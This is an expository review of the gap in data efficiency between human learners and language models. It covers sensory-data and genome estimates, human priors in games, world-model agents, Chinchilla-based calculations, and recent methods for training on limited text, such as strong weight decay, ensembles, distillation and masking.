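A child also sees, hears and touches the things that words describe. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta, has used this to argue that children receive more data than language models. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves together have about two million fibres. If each fibre carries one byte a second, the eyes deliver about 10¹⁴ bytes in those years. An earlier estimate of his assumed ten bytes a second per fibre and came to 10¹⁵ bytes, but recordings from guinea-pig retinas suggest about ten bits a second per fibre, which supports the lower figure.

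DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ bytes at four bytes per token. Measured in bytes, a four-year-old has seen about as much data, and a twelve-year-old about three times as much.

Counting tokens gives less definite answers, because there is no agreed way to divide what a person sees into tokens. Patel puts the total for all the senses at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, hundreds of times less than a large training set. The two conversion rates for video in the previous section give an even wider range. Eighteen years of waking vision come to 11 billion tokens at 30 tokens a second, and to 47 trillion at the 125,000 a second that Nvidia used for its Cosmos models. The higher figure is larger than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training set.

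People born blind provide a better test than any conversion of units of whether people learn quickly because they take in so much sensory data. Blind and deafblind people are no less intelligent than others, apart from tasks that depend directly on the missing sense. Vision probably supplies over 99% of the raw data that reaches the brain, so if the volume of data explained fast learning, blindness from birth should severely impair learning in general. Patel and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, both make this argument.

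The argument is strong against the volume of sensory data as an explanation for why people need less data, but weaker against contact with the world, because deafblind people can still touch and move things and learn from others who respond to them. Patel also argues that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words and still become fully intelligent. This is less convincing, because sign languages are complete languages and a deaf child in a signing family may receive as much language as any other child.

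Adding pictures has not yet helped small models learn language. In the 2024 BabyLM round, no entry trained on images and text beat the organisers' baselines. The 2025 round drew only one such entry, which did worse than the baselines. The organisers suspect that the ready-made image features they supplied were partly responsible, so the result may not apply to richer training on video and action.

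### What the genome can carry

Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, so a newborn might be more like a pretrained model than an untrained one. Frank lists this as one possible reason people need less data, since some psychologists believe that infants are born with basic knowledge of objects, living agents and events.

The human genome is far too small to store anything like a finished set of learned brain connections. It has about three billion letters, each one of four kinds, so it holds two bits per letter, or about 750 megabytes. Only 1 to 2% of it codes for proteins. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters take up 1.6 terabytes at one byte each, about two thousand times as much. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, so to specify them all, each bit of the genome would have to determine about 17,000 of them.

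A good learning method could easily fit in the genome, because the program that trains a large model is tiny compared with the model it produces. Patel suggests that evolution found the right settings and goals for learning, and that each person still does the equivalent of training a model's parameters within a lifetime. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist whom Patel interviewed, considers the goals the more important discovery.

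Curiosity is a plausible example of a built-in goal, and AI researchers have imitated it with some success. In the old Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points, so a program that tries random moves learns almost nothing. DeepMind's Agent57 earned rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations as well as for scoring points. In 2020 it became the first program to beat the standard human score on all 57 games of a well-known Atari collection, but it needed vastly more play than a person does. Built-in goals may therefore explain how people explore sensibly, but not how they learn so much from each experience.

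Evolution also doesn't explain why a pretrained model still needs so much data for each new skill. Patel notes that an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors, while AI companies pay many experts to write examples for their models. Any explanation of this difference must also include what people learn after birth.

### The value of earlier experience

A learner's prior is what it in effect assumes about the world before it sees the data. A good prior rules out many possibilities, so a few examples are enough to choose between the rest. Adults bring decades of experience to any new task, while many AI programs in these comparisons start with none.

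Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much prior knowledge matters. They built a game in which a figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, fetches a key and reaches a door. They then changed its appearance or controls to make familiar knowledge useless, but kept the underlying layout and goal the same. A different group of 120 people played each version without instructions.

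| Version of the game | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 |
| Gravity pulls sideways, or the arrow keys work in reverse | about 3 |
| Ladders look normal but need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 |
| Plain coloured blocks replace the objects | 4.3 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Dangerous objects look pleasant and useful ones look dangerous | 6.1 |
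| As with the disguised empty space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 |
| Decoy blocks hide the real objects | 7.7 |
| All the visual cues about objects are missing | 20 |

In the hardest version, players moved almost at random and died 40 times on average, compared with about three times in the original. Many gave up, and others said they could finish only by memorising the route. The most valuable knowledge was also the most general, namely that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike.

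Dubey and colleagues trained a program with a curiosity reward on a smaller version of the game. The program had no prior knowledge of the objects, and it needed about 4 million actions whether or not they looked familiar. People needed 3,000 actions with familiar pictures and 6,500 without them. The program slowed down only when similar things stopped looking alike. It then took nearly twice as long, probably because its image-processing network has a built-in assumption that similar things look alike.

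Prior knowledge explains a large part of the gap, but perhaps not most of it. Removing familiar pictures from the small game reduced the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to 600-fold. In the full game, people took 11 times as long, or 20 minutes, when all the cues were removed. At 3,000 actions a minute, that is about 60,000 actions, still some 70 times fewer than the program needed for an easier game. Players still knew other useful things, such as that things fall and that games have goals. The researchers had played an earlier version hundreds of times, but they struggled to finish the game themselves when they also reversed gravity and scrambled the controls.

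Experience may also improve how children learn. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed repeated vocabulary reports from the parents of 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In Frank's model, the odds that a child says a given word grow as age to the power κ. If every hour of listening were worth the same, κ would be 1, and the odds would double when age doubles. The fitted values ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, and with κ at 11 the odds rise about 2,000-fold each time age doubles. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while an older child can repeat "ibex" after hearing it a few times.

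Frank then trained versions of GPT-2 on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. The models' values of κ clustered around 1, so they did not get better at learning words as training continued. Part of the difference between children and the models could come from maturation, since children's memory and processing speed improve with age, and the parents' reports also reflect growing skill at speaking. But children can use words and grammar they already know to work out new ones, and these models showed no sign of doing so at that scale.

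Large models learn quickly from a prompt after ordinary pretraining. They can pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example or use a new programming interface after reading its documentation once. People look less exceptional at learning from few examples when compared with a leading model that already has broad knowledge. But the model keeps what it learns this way only while the material remains in its context, and changing its parameters so that it retains a new skill usually takes many more examples.

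Driving is the most disputed example. A teenager learns in about 20 hours of practice. Patel argues that even if sixteen years of physical experience are counted, the teenager has used at least a thousand times less data than self-driving cars. His estimate fits Tesla's mileage better than Waymo's. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its driver-assistance software, which at 30 miles an hour is 330 million hours, or about 3,600 times as long. Waymo's driverless cars have covered some 200 million miles, which at the same speed is about 70 times as long as the sixteen years. Neither figure measures training data directly, because companies discard much of what their cars record and also train in simulators.

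Byrnes accepts that comparing a learner's 20 or 30 hours with a fleet's mileage is unfair, but asks why nobody has made the comparison fair. If experience were all that cars lacked, a company could give an existing general-purpose algorithm the equivalent of eighteen years of videos, books and virtual worlds, then teach it to drive in 30 hours. That would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. One objection is that the resulting model might be too large to run in a car. Tesla's current onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 30 billion parameters at most, and a smaller model needs more data to perform as well. This may explain why the car's software needs so many miles, but nobody has trained a larger model in the way Byrnes describes to find out.

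### Practice in an imagined world

People can think through the consequences of an action before they try it, and some AI programs do something similar. They use real experience to learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each possible action, and then do most of their trial and error on its predictions.

Researchers test the method on Atari 100k, a set of 26 games in which a program may take only 100,000 actions per game. That is about two hours of play, according to *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026). Researchers usually scale the scores so that random play gets 0 and a professional game tester gets 1. The testers had also practised each game for about two hours, so people and programs have had similar amounts of practice.

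EfficientZero was the first program to beat the human average under this limit. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) reports a mean score of 1.90 and a median of 1.16. DQN, which began the modern work on Atari, had a mean of 2.20 and a median of 0.96 on the same games, but with 500 times as much play. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) raised the mean to 2.43 and the median to 1.29.

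EfficientZero V2 turns each screen into a compact internal state and learns to predict the next state and the reward for each action. Before each move, it searches through several imagined sequences of actions and picks the most promising one. It then trains itself to match the search results, so it learns to choose well with less searching. It also re-examines old experience with its latest world model, so it can learn from the same moment of play many times.

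The average combines very uneven results. EfficientZero V2 beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games. In Asterix, a fast game with frequent points, it scored about 62,000, while *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) gives a human reference of 8,503. In Private Eye, a detective game with long searches and rare rewards, it scored 100, and the human reference is 69,571. A person already knows that a detective should look for clues, whereas a program that starts from nothing has to find them by chance. World models can therefore make up for limited practice when feedback is frequent, but they are a poor substitute for prior knowledge of what to try.

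*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) applied the same idea to Minecraft, where finding a diamond takes a long chain of steps. Its program, Dreamer 4, was trained on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without playing the actual game. It learned to predict how the game responds to mouse and keyboard actions and to copy human players, then improved by practising in its own simulation of the game. An earlier OpenAI program, VPT, had learned from 270,000 hours of video, about a hundred times as much, and rarely got beyond making sticks. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of its hour-long attempts and found diamonds in 0.7%.

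The model needed a record of the player's actions for only a small part of that video. When Hafner and colleagues supplied actions for 100 of the 2,541 hours, its predictions were 85 to 100% as good, depending on the measure, as those of a model given all the actions. It could also predict the effect of actions in parts of the game it had seen only on video. A child who watches other people before trying something may benefit in the same way. But the program still falls far short of experienced human players, who find a diamond in about 20 minutes on average. After 2,541 hours of video, it succeeds in seven attempts out of a thousand.

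Byrnes does not think these programs narrow the gap with people in the relevant sense. He thinks the 40 million games that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, played against itself are important for understanding it, and would be even if nearly all of them had been imagined. People can also replay events in their heads, but they pay little attention to their surroundings while doing so, so replay takes time away from new experience. In his view, EfficientZero's imagined practice is useful to an engineer with plenty of compute and little data, but it does not resemble what the brain does. Others suspect that the brain unconsciously runs many fast simulations. Byrnes finds this implausible, and neither side has direct evidence of how much imagined practice a person gets.

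### How much data a larger model could save

Larger models usually learn more from the same data. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that Dreamer 4's predecessor scored higher and needed less play as its developers made it bigger. Patel puts today's leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters, while the brain has 100 trillion synapses. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, people might need less data simply because their networks are twenty times larger.

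The Chinchilla law makes it possible to estimate the most that size alone could save. Start from a compute-optimal model trained on D tokens. As the first section showed, αA/N^α equals βB/D^β at this point, so the penalty for limited size is β/α times the penalty for limited data. Together they are

A/N^α + B/D^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

With infinitely many parameters, the size penalty disappears. The developer can then reduce the data until the data penalty alone equals the old total. If the new dataset has D* tokens,

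B/D*^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

and therefore

D/D* = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The published Chinchilla exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, give a data saving of 8.5 times. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, with α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, gives 7 times. Patel makes the same argument and rounds the answer to 10. The constants A and B cancel out, so the saving is the same at every scale. With the refitted exponents, a model twenty times larger, which is the brain's supposed size advantage, would still need about a quarter of the data.

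Patel's figure applies only to compute-optimal models. Commercial developers overtrain theirs, so making those models larger would cut their data needs by more. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. On the refitted constants, a dense model with the same parameter count and dataset has a size penalty about four times its data penalty, and giving it infinitely many parameters would cut the data it needs by a factor of about 80, to around 400 billion tokens. That is still some 1,500 times what a person takes in by age 18.

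The result depends on the formula's assumption that adding parameters does not change B/D^β, the penalty for limited data. If larger models can extract more from each token than the formula allows, the saving could be greater. Videau and colleagues modify the formula by raising the sum of the penalties to a power, but this does not remove the assumption. Two models with the same sum still have the same loss, so the derivation is unchanged and only the fitted exponents can differ.

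A different training recipe could also lower B or raise β, and developers can already get by with somewhat less data by using more compute on the same text. The calculation also holds next-word loss constant, although people are worse than large models at predicting the next word. It therefore shows that size alone would not make today's training methods as data-efficient as people, but it does not rule out that a large network helps the brain when combined with a different way of learning.

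### Whether a much better algorithm is waiting

Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve from today's models. In Patel's account, developers have made little clear progress on data efficiency in recent years and have improved their models mainly with more and better data. The models can still be useful because a company can train one very wastefully and recover the cost over billions of sessions, which nobody could do with a human trainee. For jobs that regularly involve unfamiliar problems, Patel says AI companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers find a more data-efficient method.

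Byrnes also believes that the brain uses a much better method, which he expects to be an undiscovered form of reinforcement learning with a world model. He guesses that one consumer gaming chip could run a human-level AI at human speed, and even train it from scratch. He bases this guess mainly on his estimate of how much computation the brain performs, and only in small part on data efficiency.

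Critics of this view reply that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons between experienced people and programs that start from nothing, or between large brains and small models. They expect familiar methods, including world models, repeated use of old experience, synthetic data and larger networks, to close most of the remaining gap. Because these methods usually save data by using more compute, the critics expect training human-level AI to take at least a thousand times more compute than a gaming chip can provide. They see no need for a major discovery, though they accept that some algorithmic ideas are still missing.

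The evidence so far partly supports both sides. EfficientZero needed one five-hundredth as much Atari play as DQN, which shows that better algorithms can save a great deal of data, at least in small and predictable worlds. EfficientZero and Dreamer 4 saved data by doing more computation for each hour of real experience, as the critics would expect. But a brief early stage of training on patterns from cellular automata, which are simple grid-based programs, appears to save both data and compute. Nobody has achieved a saving in language comparable to the one in Atari. BabyLM competitors have spent several years training models on no more words than a child encounters, and the models still lack most of a child's understanding.

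The brain is Byrnes's strongest evidence, if it does as little computation as he thinks. Published estimates run from roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, or between 6 × 10²¹ and 6 × 10²⁵ operations over the 5.7 × 10⁸ seconds of an eighteen-year childhood. Even the top of this range is about a sixteenth of the estimated training compute for GPT-6 Astra, although the range leaves out the evolutionary search that produced the brain. If these estimates are right, a learning method exists that needs far less data and less compute than today's models. If nerve cells do much more computation than the estimates assume, people may learn from so few words by using a great deal of compute, as the critics expect AI to do.

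## Spending more compute on the same data

The easiest way to use more compute when text is limited is to train on the same text again. A few extra passes help almost as much as new text, but later passes help less and eventually make the model worse. Since 2025, researchers have raised this limit by regularizing the model more strongly during training and by averaging the predictions of many models. The best of these methods do as well with 100 million tokens as ordinary training does with more than a billion.

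### What repeated passes are worth

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared models that had repeated a dataset with models of the same size that read fresh text once. Suppose a model makes R passes over U unique tokens, and a single pass over U_eq fresh tokens would bring it to the same loss. The average value of a repeated token is then

η = (U_eq − U) / (RU − U)

An η of 1 means repeated tokens are as good as fresh ones, and 0 means they add nothing. For the second pass, η was between 0.87 and 1.02 at every training length tested. Later passes helped less, especially with larger models. Four passes over a billion tokens helped a model with 59 million parameters as much as 3.4 billion fresh tokens would have, and a model with a billion parameters as much as 2.8 billion would have.

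Repeated data stays useful for more passes when a model is trained on more tokens per parameter. The average value of a repeated token falls to one half after roughly 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 passes, where N is the number of parameters and D is the total number of tokens processed, including repeats. That is about five passes at 20 tokens per parameter and ten at 300.

Loss on new text starts to rise when the model overfits, memorising details of its training text that do not recur elsewhere, even as its predictions on the training text keep improving. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter model for 100 epochs on 75 million tokens. Its loss reached a minimum of 4.015 at epoch 16 and then climbed for the rest of the run.

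Larger models overfit sooner if the dataset stays the same. Chai and Xiong trained models on a billion unique tokens and found that loss was lowest after about 15 passes for a model with 127 million parameters, but after fewer than four for one with 2 billion. When they gave larger models proportionally more web text, the best number of passes stayed close to four at every size.

The order of the repeats also matters. Training on each portion of text many times in a row, instead of once per epoch, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. At four bytes per token, that is about 1.3 on the per-token scale used so far. Repetition raised the loss sooner on code than on prose. After 16 passes over 200 million tokens of code, a small model's loss was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the same model's loss on books had not begun to rise.

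### The effective-data formula

Most attempts to predict these effects start from a formula that Muennighoff and colleagues first published in 2023. It replaces D in the Chinchilla law with an effective amount of data:

D_eff = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−r/R*))]

Here r is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. When r is small, the bracket is close to 1 + r, so each repeat counts almost fully. As r grows, the bracket approaches a limit of 1 + R*. With R* at 15, about the value Muennighoff and colleagues fitted, four passes count as 3.7, sixteen count as 10.5, and the limit is 16. They applied a similar discount to parameters beyond the compute-optimal number for the dataset.

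This formula cannot produce a rising loss, so it describes repetition only while repetition still helps. D_eff grows with every pass, so the predicted loss keeps falling, if only by a tiny amount, or at worst stays where it was after the first pass because the repeats add nothing. But in Chai and Xiong's experiments, about a quarter of the repeated runs that had a single-pass counterpart ended with a higher loss than that counterpart.

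### Stronger weight decay

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford University (2025) asked how low the loss can go when the data are fixed and compute is unlimited. They began with the standard recipe of repeating the data and enlarging the model, using 200 million tokens of web text. Past a certain point, both steps increased the loss. A model with 300 million parameters overfitted after too many passes over the data, and a model with 1.4 billion did worse than one with 600 million, even with the best number of passes for each. The lowest loss the standard recipe reached was 3.75. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen the same kind of overfitting, but left most of those runs out when they fitted their formula.

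Kim and colleagues solved the problem with regularisation, which covers any measure that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. The most common is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter stays large only if the training text keeps pushing it away from zero. A pattern that runs through the whole dataset does this at almost every step, while an oddity on a single page does it once per epoch, so weight decay removes the oddity from the model first.

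Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1, a default inherited from GPT-3. Kim and colleagues found that the best values were 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million and 3.2 for both 600 million and 1.4 billion, which is about 30 times the default. After they tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes together for each size, the loss fell with every increase in size. The four models fit the curve

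L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions of parameters. Each doubling of the model roughly halves its distance from 3.43, whereas in the Chinchilla law a doubling removes only about a fifth of the size penalty.

The asymptote of this training recipe is 3.43, the loss it would approach on this dataset with unlimited compute. Kim and colleagues propose comparing recipes by their asymptotes when data are scarce and compute is not, because the recipe with the lower asymptote reaches a lower loss given enough compute. Asymptotes are always extrapolated, here from four model sizes. When the team repeated the work with three random seeds, the estimates varied by up to 0.02.

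### Averaging several models

A developer can also train several models and average their predictions instead of enlarging one model. The models in such an ensemble are trained on the same text and differ only in their random starting values and the order of the training data. Suppose two models give the true next token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. Their losses are 0.69 and 2.30, which average 1.50. The average of the two probabilities is 0.3, which has a loss of only 1.20. Because loss rises more and more steeply as the probability falls, the ensemble's loss is never higher than the average loss of its members, and it is lower whenever they disagree. Kim and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the probabilities, with much the same effect.

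The best ensembles therefore consist of models that are good individually but make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues cite one theory of why the mistakes differ. If the data contain several clues to the right answer, a single model tends to learn only one of them, and separately trained models happen to learn different ones.

As the number of 300-million-parameter models in the ensemble grew, the loss approached 3.34. An ensemble of three was enough to beat 3.43, the predicted limit for a single model of any size. Training each member with more passes and weaker weight decay than is best for a single model made it overfit more, but lowered the ensemble's limit to 3.27. The joint recipe, which increases both the size and the number of models, had a limit of 3.17.

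| Recipe for 200 million tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
| Standard training, best run | 3.75 |
| One ever-larger model with strong weight decay | 3.43 (asymptote) |
| Ever more models of 300 million parameters | 3.34 (asymptote) |
| The same, with settings retuned for an ensemble | 3.27 (asymptote) |
| Ever more and ever-larger models | 3.17 (asymptote) |

To express the gains as amounts of data, the team repeated the experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. The standard recipe would need 2.29 times as much data to match the single-model asymptote and 5.17 times as much to match the joint recipe. The largest saving without extrapolation was 3.75-fold, from an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models.

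For each recipe, the best loss followed a curve of the form L = E + A/D^α. The recipes had nearly the same E, about 1.9, and nearly the same α, between 0.23 and 0.24, and differed mainly in A. Two recipes with equal E and α reach the same loss when A₁/D₁^α = A₂/D₂^α, so the ratio of the data they need is

D₁/D₂ = (A₁/A₂)^(1/α)

This ratio does not depend on the size of the dataset, so Kim and colleagues expect the saving to persist with more data. Because the exponent is small, even a modest improvement in loss is equivalent to a large increase in data. The joint recipe removes only about a third of the reducible loss, but with α near 0.235, achieving the same reduction through data alone would take five times as much text.

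An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members, but distillation avoids most of that extra compute. An ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models had a loss of 3.32, compared with 3.57 for the best single model of that size. The team had the ensemble generate text, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on the mixture. This student reached a loss of 3.36, keeping 83% of the ensemble's gain. A single model could also teach a new one of the same size and design. That student did much better than its teacher and matched the loss of 3.43 predicted for an infinitely large model. The real text had to stay in the mixture because models trained only on generated text can get worse.

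The lower losses also brought better results on three sets of questions about science and everyday physics, which the team used only after choosing its recipes. The best ensemble did 9% better on average than the best model without the extra regularisation.

In another test, Kim and colleagues continued training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models, using 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on all 73 billion. They count this as a 17.5-fold reduction in data, but that figure is generous because the 73-billion-token run kept its original settings, and smaller batches alone had raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. Extra weight decay did not help in this experiment.

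### From 2.4× to 12.9× on the Slowrun benchmark

*NanoGPT Slowrun* (Q Labs, 2026) is a public contest that opened in February. Every entrant gets the same 100 million tokens of web text, about a third of what a person hears and reads by age 18. The lowest loss wins, and the main track has almost no limit on compute. Q Labs first reported a data efficiency of 2.4×, then 5.5×, and then 10× in March. In June, *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) raised the figure to 12.9×, which appears to be the highest published result so far.

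These numbers can't be compared directly because they use different baselines. The first two compare the entries with modded-nanogpt, which contestants had tuned heavily for fast training, and the later ones with nanochat, a more ordinary model. Mandal and colleagues give nanochat's loss for datasets between 100 million and 2 billion tokens, so all the entries can be put on one scale. The table does this for some of the records and gives their training time in chip-hours (hours of training multiplied by the number of H100 chips).

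| Date in 2026 | Main change | Loss | Chip-hours | Data efficiency against nanochat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | One large model with strong weight decay | 3.402 | 6 | 3.9× |
| 27 February | Ensemble of eight models | 3.264 | 54 | 5.2× |
| 7 March | Each model also imitates the previous one | 3.126 | 128 | 8.0× |
| 19 March | Larger models that reuse some layers more often | 3.045 | 704 | 10.1× |
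| 23 April | More models and an extra prediction task | 3.001 | 2,176 | 12.1× |
| June | q0 | 2.987 | – | 12.9× |

According to Q Labs, the March ensemble had ten models of 1.8 billion parameters each, or 18 billion in total. Between the first entry and the April entry, compute rose about 350-fold while data efficiency only tripled, and part of that gain came from better methods. On a separate track with a limit of one hour on eight chips, entrants lowered the loss from 3.402 to 3.195 in two months. That is an improvement from 3.9× to 6.1× on the nanochat scale, with hardly any extra compute.

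Plain repetition also accounts for a good part of q0's 12.9× on Slowrun, because the nanochat reference is trained on its text only once. In Mandal and colleagues' setup, one model trained for four ordinary passes reaches a loss of 3.365, which already counts as 4.0×. Kim and colleagues measured their 5.17× against a standard recipe that itself repeats the data, so the 12.9× does not mean that q0 is two and a half times as efficient as their joint recipe.

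The main advance in q0 is a way to build an ensemble with less compute. If every member starts from random parameters, each has to learn the basics of English again. Mandal and colleagues instead save many members from one long run. The learning rate starts high and falls over two epochs while weight decay rises, so that the model settles into a good solution, and the program saves a copy. The learning rate then jumps back up, which moves the model away from that solution so that it can settle into another. After eight of these cycles, each new copy also learns to match the full set of probabilities that the previous copy assigned. These contain more information than the text alone, such as which wrong words were nearly right. Finally, the program uses 132,000 tokens of separate text to set how much each copy counts in the average. Copies that correct the others' mistakes often count more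 than copies with a lower loss.

With a total of 256 epochs, q0 produced 128 copies from two long runs and reached a loss of 3.003. Eight separately trained models reached 3.048 with the same total, and q0 matched that loss after only 56 epochs. Without the imitation step, q0's final loss was 3.028. Increasing the total from 256 to 960 epochs lowered the loss by only 0.016, to the record of 2.987.

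The final ensemble averaged 66.0% on the same three sets of exam questions that Kim and colleagues used, compared with 64.4% for the eight separate models. Mandal and colleagues convert these scores to data efficiencies of 16× and 12.2×. These efficiency figures are uncertain because the scores have errors of about one percentage point and nanochat's average barely changed between 800 million and 1.2 billion tokens.

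### Larger models or more passes

When compute grows and the dataset does not, a developer can train a larger model or make more passes over the data. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended doing both, increasing the number of passes slightly faster than the model's size. Several scaling laws from 2026 lead to different recommendations.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count repeated tokens as fully fresh in the Chinchilla law and then add a penalty for overfitting. The simplest version is

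L = E + A/N^α + B/[U(1 + r)]^β + P × r × N/U

where P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of extra passes r and with the number of parameters per unique token. In the early passes the data term falls faster than the penalty grows, and later the penalty grows faster, so the predicted loss turns upward. In a fuller version with four fitted constants, each extra pass does more damage than the last. Above a certain compute budget, this version recommends a larger model and fewer passes.

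Lovelace and colleagues tested each law by training the model it predicted would perform best. The table gives the results for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

| Law | Parameters | Passes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, with repeats counted as fresh | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
| Effective data | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
| Overfitting penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

At half this compute, the models that the two older laws recommended had lower losses, 2.94 and 2.93, so a developer who followed either law would have used twice the compute to train a worse model.

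Chai and Xiong found that the cost of repetition depends on almost the same combination of quantities, z = (R − 1)N/U, but they advise increasing model size and the number of passes together. In their fit, the best value of each rises roughly with the square root of compute. For 500 million unique tokens, this continues up to 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, after which any further compute raises the loss. This conflicts less with the findings of Lovelace and colleagues than it appears to, because Chai and Xiong's main experiments stopped at 361 million parameters and every model in them processed at least five tokens per parameter, while the 2.2-billion-parameter model in the table processed 0.7. Chai and Xiong accept that any further gains would have to come from large models of that kind.

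Bryant and Liu treat passes and size quite differently. Their replacement for the Chinchilla formula is

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + cN^γ/U^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that guesses at random and is the upper limit on L. T counts all the tokens processed, including repeats. The last part of h represents overfitting. It depends on the model's size and the amount of unique data but not on the number of passes, because L here means the lowest loss at any point in the run. A developer who saves the model when its loss is lowest wastes only compute by training for too long.

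Under this law extra passes can only help, while a model can be too large for its dataset. With unlimited passes the undertraining term b/T^β disappears. Setting the derivative of the other two terms to zero gives the best size:

N* = (αa × U^δ / γc)^(1/(α + γ))

Once the model has this many parameters, only more passes can lower the loss. When Bryant and Liu include the price of data in their law, the best choice shifts towards smaller datasets and more passes as data become more expensive. They tested the law on image recognition, physics simulations and language models by predicting the runs with the most compute or the most data from the other runs. It made the smallest errors in 16 of 18 tests, so its general shape has good support. But the best size N* depends on the training recipe, and Kim and colleagues found no such maximum once they tuned weight decay for each model.

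Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, followed Kim's approach and tuned the passes, learning rate and weight decay for 20 combinations of model size and dataset. They summarise the best results with a law called SoftQ:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1 + α)))^(α/ρ)

SoftQ does not include the number of passes over the data because it assumes the best number is used. It raises the sum of the two penalties to a power, as does the formula that Videau and colleagues fitted to ordinary training runs. A shortage of data can therefore hurt a large model more than a small one, as it did in the experiments, whereas the Chinchilla law predicts the same harm at every size. SoftQ's typical error was 0.008, compared with 0.027 for the Chinchilla law and 0.023 for Muennighoff's, and it also fitted the results from Kim and colleagues best. It predicts that larger models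 are always better, with diminishing gains. SoftQ is unreliable far beyond the 400 million tokens of its largest dataset, since it implies an irreducible loss of 0.31, compared with 1.82 for the refitted Chinchilla law.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in regularisation strength. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, while Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%. Large models and extra passes soon do harm when regularisation is weak, but with strong regularisation large models keep improving and need fewer passes than small ones. Kim's best results came from 16 passes at the two smaller model sizes and 8 at the two larger. For a developer who can tune weight decay, the evidence favours training a larger model for a moderate number of passes, and then using an ensemble.

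### Varying the task on each pass

A model memorises less if it has a different prediction task each time it sees the same text. Diffusion language models are trained this way. Each training pass hides a new random selection of the tokens in a passage, from almost none to all of them, and the model predicts the hidden tokens from those that remain. Earlier studies found that when data are scarce, diffusion models overfit much less than ordinary models and reach a lower loss.

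Xu and colleagues traced most of that advantage to weak regularisation in the ordinary models. They trained both types with 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss fell to 3.48 and the ordinary model's to 3.42. The diffusion figures are upper bounds on the true loss, so the two types were then about equal. In practice, diffusion models need many steps to generate good text, handle answers of varying length awkwardly and lack the mature software available for ordinary models.

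Ordinary models can also be trained with hidden tokens, without these drawbacks. Xu and colleagues trained a model on each passage twice, once intact and once with random tokens masked, and it predicted the next token both times. Masking lowered the loss at every model size, even when added to strong weight decay. The gain grew from 0.006 for a model with 72 million parameters to 0.03 for one with 1.4 billion, whose loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that this is worth about 1.3 times as much unique data. Each training step takes more compute, but the finished model runs as before. The largest benchmark improvement was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the model with 1.4 billion parameters rose from 45% to 55%. Guessing scores 50%, so the model went from 5 points below chance to 5 points above it.

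Chen and colleagues tried a wider range of changes on their small model. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones lowered the best loss from 4.015 to 3.841, compared with 3.910 for masking the same share. Random tokens may be harder to handle because the model has to detect the errors from context, while a mask shows where the gap is. Presenting half of the passages backwards also helped, as did occasionally having the model predict a token further ahead. Combining all three changes, with fewer random tokens, lowered the loss to 3.805. However, they used a weight decay of only 0.033, a third of the usual value, so stronger weight decay might have achieved some of the same gain.

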